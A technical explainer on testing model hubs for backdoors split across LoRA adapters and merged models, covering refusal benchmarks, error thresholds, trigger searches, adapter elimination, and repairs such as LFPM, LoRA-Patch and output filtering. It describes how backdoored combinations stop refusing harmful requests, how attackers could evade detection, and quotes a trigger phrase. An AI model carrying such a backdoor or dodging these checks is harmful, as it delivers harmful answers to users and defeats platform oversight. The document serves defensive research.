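The inputs should include questions from each adapter's advertised task. If the combination cannot answer them, an adapter may have failed to load, and the model may look safe only because half of the backdoor is missing. The harmful requests should cover several kinds of harm. Harmless requests test whether the model has started to refuse too much, but not whether it has become less likely to refuse harmful requests. On Llama3-8B, Ding's colluding pair refused 1.9 per cent of harmless requests and the base model 1.3 per cent, so testing the pair only on everyday questions would not have revealed the backdoor.

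Using the same requests throughout also lets the tester compare answers request by request. Suppose the base model answers two of 30 harmful requests. With only the first adapter it answers none, with only the second it answers one, and with both it answers 18. At least 15 of those 18 requests got an answer only from the combination. Reading a few of these answers takes minutes and shows whether they are harmful or the judge misclassified them.

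The same judge has to score every run. On HarmBench, Ding measured a rate of 26.4 per cent for the base model with Llama Guard 3 and 5.6 per cent with HarmBench's own classifier. For the colluding pair, the rates were 90.4 and 60.5 per cent. A tester who scored the base model with one judge and the pair with the other could overstate the increase by almost 30 percentage points or understate it by about 20.

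### What harmful requests reveal

Colluding LoRA and TrojanMerge cause a general loss of refusals, which a benchmark of plain harmful requests catches. With Ding's adapter pairs combined, Gemma2-2B answered 47.8 per cent of HarmBench requests, Llama3-8B answered 60.5 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B answered 68.6 per cent.

The pairs differed from the base models even more clearly on AdvBench. HarmBench's classifier labelled none of the three base models' or six single adapters' answers to AdvBench requests as harmful, but it labelled between 80.4 and 91.1 per cent of the pairs' answers as harmful. Five requests could therefore be enough for a first test, because a pair that gives harmful answers to 80.4 per cent of requests would do so for at least two of five more than 99 per cent of the time. But Ding also used AdvBench requests in training, so another attacker's pair might answer fewer of them.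 He does not report how often his benign coding adapter answered them.

An attacker could also train the combination to keep refusing public requests while answering others. Nobody appears to have reported such an attack, but a hub can guard against it with little effort by writing some requests of its own and keeping them private.

These benchmarks can miss a backdoor that needs an input trigger as well as the right combination. SMOKE's merged Qwen model, for example, answered no harmful requests without the trigger. Refusal tests also miss harm unrelated to refusal, such as a wrong label from a classifier or a picture with the wrong object in it. To catch these, the tester has to compare the combination's ordinary outputs with the correct ones.

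### Search for an unknown trigger

To look for an input trigger, the tester adds candidate phrases to the prompts and checks whether any of them changes the combination's behaviour. Lelle used 42 phrases from ten categories to study how backdoors in single adapters respond, and the same list could be tried on a combination. Testing each phrase with 30 harmful requests requires 1,260 answers. At the speed assumed earlier (400 requests in 24 minutes), that takes about 76 minutes per combination, compared with less than two minutes without the phrases. A classifier that answers in one word would need far less time.

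Trying many phrases also produces more false alarms. If a harmless combination has a 1.5 per cent chance of failing with any one phrase, and the results are independent, it has a 47 per cent chance of failing with at least one of 42. The tester should therefore use new requests to retest any phrase that produces a failure before treating it as a trigger.

The larger problem is the number of possible phrases. SMOKE's trigger is a meaningless sequence of three words, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives a trillion three-word sequences. A search can succeed only if the backdoor also responds to similar phrases, and some backdoors respond to very few. When Lelle used the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the adapters still responded if the verb or the ending changed, but not if the capitalization changed.

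The detection threshold Lelle set on a 1.5-billion-parameter model also worked without adjustment on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. A hub therefore gains more from adding phrases than from refining the threshold. For image classifiers, tools can search for a visual trigger directly, but Neural Cleanse and Scale-Up both missed LoBAM in merged models.

Huo and colleagues found a possible sign of a backdoor that can be checked without the trigger. They calculated the refusal direction in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. A clean adapter turned this direction moderately away from the base model's, and five backdoored adapters turned it much further. A tester could make the same comparison for a combination in seconds, but one clean adapter is too few to set a threshold. The result also may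 not apply to backdoors that are split across adapters or that do something other than switch off refusals, because all five switched off refusals and each was complete in one adapter. An attacker can also train an adapter to keep the direction close to the base model's, as Huo and colleagues did in a later experiment.

### A threshold for 30 requests

Suppose the tester sends 30 randomly chosen harmful requests and flags any combination that answers ten or more. Ding's measurements give realistic answer rates for estimating both kinds of error. His benign coding adapter alone answered 16.0 per cent of HarmBench requests, and adding the style adapter barely changed this, so we can use 16.0 per cent as the rate for a harmless combination that refuses somewhat less than usual. The colluding pair answered 60.5 per cent.

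If the model answers each request independently with probability p, the probability of exactly k answers out of 30 is

C(30, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)³⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests from 30. A false alarm occurs when the harmless combination gives ten or more answers, so its probability is the sum of this expression from k = 10 to 30 with p = 0.160. This comes to 1.5 per cent. The test misses the colluding pair when it gives nine or fewer. The sum from k = 0 to 9 with p = 0.605 is 0.07 per cent, or about one test in 1,400.

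Moving the threshold lowers one error and raises the other:

| Flag at | False alarm at 16.0% | Missed pair at 60.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more answers | 19.4% | 0.0007% |
| 10 or more answers | 1.5% | 0.07% |
| 13 or more answers | 0.04% | 1.8% |

A threshold of ten is reasonable for this model and this judge, but it does not carry over to others. Ding's weaker pair on Gemma2-2B answered 47.8 per cent of the requests, and the test would miss it 3.7 per cent of the time. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the base Llama model would fail a quarter of the tests even without adapters. Mistral-7B, which answered 48 per cent of the requests in the experiments by Ma and colleagues, would fail about 96 per cent of the tests without adapters. The tester should therefore run the base model and some benign combinations first, then set the threshold above their results. If the base model already answers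 half of the harmful requests, a refusal test can detect little, and it may be better to change the base model.

These error rates account only for random sampling error. They do not include the risk that the tester used the wrong coefficients or that the backdoor needs a trigger, and sending more requests would not reduce either risk.

### Test flagged pairs again

A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for one deployment becomes a problem on a hub. At 1 per cent, testing 49,995,000 pairs gives about 500,000 false alarms. If the hub contained ten colluding pairs and the test caught them all, only about one alarm in 50,000 would be real. A hub could not block half a million pairs, or accuse their publishers, on that evidence.

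The number of alarms depends on how many harmless pairs resemble Ding's coding adapter. If the threshold for failing is ten answers out of 30, a pair that answers 5.6 per cent of the requests, as the base Llama model does, fails about three times in a million. The hub would get about 160 alarms if every pair were like that, and about 750,000 if every pair answered 16.0 per cent. A hub can estimate its own number by testing a few thousand random pairs first.

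Retesting flagged pairs with new requests removes most of the flags that arose by chance. The hub could give each flagged pair 100 new requests and keep the flag only if the pair answers at least 35. A pair with a true answer rate of 16.0 per cent would keep its flag about three times in a million, and one with a rate of 60.5 per cent would almost always keep it. At the same speed as before, retesting 500,000 pairs would add 5.7 GPU-years to the 171 GPU-years needed for the 30-request tests of all the pairs.

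The second test needs new requests because reusing the first 30 would repeat any chance effect of that selection. Some pairs will still fail both tests without an attack. If merging accidentally removed half of the refusals in one of every 1,000 harmless pairs, about 50,000 pairs would fail both tests. Their publishers would have done nothing malicious, but the merged models would still refuse less often, which is a good reason for a company not to deploy them, whoever made them.

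### Find the adapters responsible

When a combination fails, the tester can remove one adapter at a time and repeat the test. For example, a combination might contain five adapters, for style, mathematics, coding, Hindi and medicine. As in the invented example used throughout, the style and mathematics adapters each push the model 0.6 away from refusal, and refusal fails above 1.0. The other three adapters do not push the model away from refusal.

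| Adapter removed | Remaining push | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | No |
| Style | 0.6 | Yes |
| Mathematics | 0.6 | Yes |
| Coding | 1.2 | No |
| Hindi | 1.2 | No |
| Medicine | 1.2 | No |

The harm disappears only when the tester removes the style or the mathematics adapter, so the harm depends on both. A final test with only those two loaded confirms the result. This takes six tests, while testing every pair among the five adapters would take ten. For ten adapters, the numbers are 11 and 45. With the rule of ten answers out of 30 and Ding's rates, the chance that all five removal tests give the right result is about 97 per cent.

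When the tester removes an adapter, the others must keep their coefficients. If the software averages five adapters, each has a coefficient of 0.2, and averaging the remaining four would raise it to 0.25, so the tester would be changing two things at once. TIES causes a similar problem, because removing one adapter can reverse the sign that TIES assigns to a weight. In that case, the tester can repeat the search with the adapters stacked, provided the stacked combination also shows the harm.

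This procedure fails when the attacker has planted more adapters than the backdoor needs. Suppose that the medicine adapter also belongs to the attacker and pushes 0.6. The total is now 1.8, and removing any one of the three leaves 1.2. The model misbehaves in all five removal tests, so no adapter appears responsible. Two separate colluding pairs in one stack would give the same result, because removing one adapter disables only one pair.

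The tester can get around this by leaving an adapter out whenever the harm persists without it:

1. Remove the style adapter. The push is 1.2 and the harm persists, so leave it out.
2. Remove the mathematics adapter. The push falls to 0.6 and the model refuses, so put it back.
3. Remove the coding adapter. The harm persists, so leave it out.
4. Remove the Hindi adapter. The harm persists, so leave it out.
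5. Remove the medicine adapter. The model refuses, so put it back.

The mathematics and medicine adapters remain, and together they are enough to cause the harm. The search missed the style adapter only because that adapter came first. To find it, the tester removes the mathematics adapter from the original five and searches again, and this time the style and medicine adapters remain. The tester repeats this until the remaining adapters pass. Stopping after the first pair would leave a working backdoor in the user's stack.

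The search assumes that removing an adapter never makes the model more harmful, but Ding's coding adapter was more harmful alone than when combined with his mathematics adapter. The tester should therefore run the full test on whatever stack the user keeps.

Two adapters can both be necessary for the harmful behavior even if only one publisher is an attacker. With an upload like SMOKE's, the partner is an ordinary model from an honest developer. Testing each suspect with several unrelated adapters can help show whether one or both publishers are attackers. An adapter that produces harmful behavior with many partners is the likely source, but if the behavior appears only when the two suspects are combined, the test is inconclusive.

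### Repair by subtracting a backdoor

Some researchers have tried to repair the merged model instead of rejecting it. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) define a backdoor vector as the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned on the same task. Adding this vector to a clean model installs the backdoor, and subtracting it weakens the attack.

A defender does not have the attacker's vector, so Pawlak and colleagues propose subtracting the vector of a different backdoor from the merged model. The defender trains this simple backdoor on any dataset, with a white square as the trigger. The method can work only if different backdoors change the weights in similar ways. They found that adding one attack's vector often strengthened another attack, even when the two used patches in different places. The effect was weaker when the attacks had different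 target classes or came from different tasks, and a defender who knows nothing about the attack has to expect both differences.

Suppose the attacker's vector is (1, 0) and the defender's is (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

(1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8)

The backdoor part has fallen from 1 to 0.4, but the model now also contains an unrelated change of −0.8, which can damage its ordinary skills.

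*From Parameters to Feature Space* reports such damage for this method. Subtraction lowered BadMerging's attack success rate only from 98.42 to 64.18 per cent, while the merged model's average accuracy on six image tasks fell from 63.62 to 42.85 per cent. Against LoBAM, the method lowered the attack success rate from 86.12 to 8.56 per cent, but accuracy fell almost as much as it did in the BadMerging test. A rival team ran these tests and chose how strongly to subtract, so the original developers might have found a better balance between removing the backdoor and preserving accuracy. Pawlak and colleagues assume a single malicious upload, which excludes split backdoors.

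### Repair in feature space

The rival method, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), was published in June 2026. It works on features, the 512 numbers that the image encoder produces for each picture. It first uses 10,000 ordinary photographs to look for a 16-dimensional part of the feature space that matters little for recognising what a picture shows. It then learns a pattern to stand in for the unknown trigger, one that strongly changes this part and leaves the rest nearly unchanged.

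Next, the defender trains a repair model, starting from the base model, to classify pictures correctly with and without the pattern. The final model mixes its weight update with that of the suspicious merge:

new update = (1 − α) × merged update + α × repair update

The training also covers mixtures of the two models, so the backdoor should stay weak over a range of α. LFPM mixes the models' features instead of building each intermediate model. This takes less computation, but it is accurate only if features change roughly in proportion to the weights.

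| | BadMerging: attack success | BadMerging: accuracy | LoBAM: attack success | LoBAM: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 98.42% | 63.62% | 86.12% | 58.36% |
| Subtracting a backdoor vector | 64.18% | 42.85% | 8.56% | 38.77% |
| LFPM | 0.49% | 58.67% | 3.84% | 54.45% |

The average does not show how unevenly accuracy fell across tasks. In the BadMerging experiment, accuracy on pet photographs hardly changed, but on satellite images it fell from 62.16 to 45.66 per cent. That loss would make the repair unacceptable to a user who merged the models for satellite images.

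Against LoBAM, which uses LoRA, two older training methods did about as well as LFPM once they used its pattern. They lowered attack success to about 3 per cent, with accuracy one or two points below LFPM's. Finding the pattern may therefore matter more than the rest of the method. The mixing also accounts for some of the effect. In the LoBAM experiments α was 0.8, so the merged update kept only a fifth of its strength, and a backdoor may fade at that strength without any special training.

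LFPM also worked in harder tests. With TIES, simple averaging and another merge method, it lowered BadMerging's success rate from at least 96 per cent to about 1 per cent. When the attacker knew about the defence and trained against it, the rate after repair was 2.38 per cent. When two independent attackers contributed to one merge, the rate was 0.68 per cent for one target task and 9.84 per cent for the other. The second task has ten classes, so 9.84 per cent is about what chance would give.

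Each of those two attackers supplied a complete backdoor, so the experiment did not test a split one. LFPM might work on MergeBackdoor, since the merged model responds to a trigger and LFPM doesn't need to examine the parts. But the experiments use only CLIP image models, and it is not obvious what would replace the learned pattern for a chat model that has stopped refusing requests even without a trigger.

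### Steer the model back towards refusal

LoRA-Patch is meant for language models and leaves all the weights alone. Huo and colleagues calculate the refusal direction of the base model and of the model with the suspicious adapter. While the model generates its answer, they add a fixed correction to the activations in its last eight layers. Let b be the base model's direction and c the adapted model's, both scaled to length 1. The correction is

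1.1b + 0.6o

where o is the part of c at right angles to b, also scaled to length 1. If b is (1, 0) and c is (0.8, 0.6), then o is (0, 1) and the correction is (1.1, 0.6). Most of it follows the trusted base model, and the remainder adjusts it to the way the adapter has changed the activations.

They tested the patch on five kinds of backdoor, each of which switched off refusals when the trigger was in the prompt. The adapters were for school mathematics:

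| Average over five backdoors | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.77% | 38.97% | 72.27% | 70.27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.74% | 40.20% | 70.60% | 69.20% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.18% | 50.11% | 59.68% | 57.40% |

The patch takes about 15 seconds to build and works better than further fine-tuning, pruning or another training method, which all hardly reduced the attacks. But patched models still answer between 39 and 50 per cent of triggered harmful requests, so they are not safe to deploy. The patch worked even less well with adapters for commonsense questions on Mistral-7B, where it lowered the average rate only from 78.59 to 71.12 per cent.

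Stronger steering suppresses more of the backdoor but also lowers accuracy. In one test on Llama-3-8B, raising both strengths lowered attack success from 22.22 to 10.10 per cent and mathematics accuracy from 72.33 to 66.33 per cent. The results are even more sensitive to the choice of layers. When Huo and colleagues steered all the layers, accuracy fell to 0 and attack success rose to 100 per cent. Pushing every answer towards refusal may also make the model refuse harmless questions. Mathematics scores are a poor measure of this, so a user of the patch should test for it separately.

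An attacker who expects the patch can weaken it. When Huo and colleagues trained adapters to keep their refusal directions close to the base model's, the patch cut the attack success rate by 22 per cent of its original value on average, instead of 56 per cent.

None of the five was a split backdoor, but LoRA-Patch still seems the most natural of the three repairs to try on Colluding LoRA, because that attack also works by weakening refusals. The defender would have to calculate the correction with all the adapters loaded, since each adapter alone leaves refusals intact. The patch would not help against LoRango, which changes pictures without involving refusals.

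### Remove an adapter instead of repairing the merge

Removing one adapter is simpler than any of these repairs, because a split backdoor stops working when one of its parts is missing. Unloading either of Ding's two adapters, for example, restores the model's refusals. The user loses one skill, but the model needs no extra training, and the tester has already measured the remaining model. If the user needs both skills, replacing one adapter with a similar one from another publisher is safer than trying to repair the original pair, though the new pair needs its own test.

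Lowering the coefficients is less dependable, because it can leave the model only just below the threshold, within reach of a jailbreak prompt.

What a defender should reject depends on where the harm appeared:

| Test result | Decision |
|---|---|
| One adapter is harmful alone | Reject that adapter in every combination |
| The harm appears only together and recurs with new requests | Block the combination and test both adapters with other partners |
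| A small, repeatable rise, such as the coding adapter's 16.0% | Decide by use: acceptable for a private coding tool, perhaps not for a public chatbot |
| The combination fails once and passes the longer test | Allow it and keep the record |

If a hub blocks only one pair, both files stay available, and users can still assemble the backdoor if the attacker has published a third adapter that works with either of them. The hub should therefore keep both files out of new combinations until it has tested them more widely, although one of the publishers may be innocent. Repair is also less useful to a hub than to a company, because a repaired merge is a new model for one set of adapters, and a hub that distributes the adapters separately cannot make people use it.

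### Filter the answers at run time

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. It works the same way regardless of which adapters are loaded or whether the prompt contained a trigger, so it also covers combinations that nobody has tested.

Ding did not test a filter as a defence, but the scores from his two judges allow an estimate. Llama Guard 3 flagged 90.4 per cent of the Llama pair's HarmBench answers, so as a filter it would have let 9.6 per cent through. HarmBench's classifier called 60.5 per cent of the answers harmful. If both judges scored the same answers, the filter would have stopped at least 84 per cent of the harmful ones, even if every answer it let through was harmful. For the pairs on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-2B, the minimums are 93 and 80 per cent. At most a tenth of the requests would then have produced a harmful answer that reached the user. LoRA-Patch left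 much higher rates, though on different attacks.

Filtering requires running an additional model on every answer, and it wrongly blocks some of them. Llama Guard 3 flagged 26.4 per cent of the base model's answers on HarmBench, far more than HarmBench's classifier did. Those were answers to harmful requests, so the rate does not show how often the filter would interrupt an ordinary conversation, which a platform has to measure on its own traffic.

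A content filter detects prohibited content, but many backdoors produce none. When a backdoored prompt filter like Lelle's lets an attack through, it outputs only the word "BENIGN". A MergeBackdoor model gives a wrong label that would be acceptable for another input, and LoRango can replace a picture's main object with another harmless one. An image filter could still stop LoRango's violent or sexual pictures. A platform has to guard against the harmless-looking changes by testing with inputs whose correct outputs are known, or by not loading the two adapters together.
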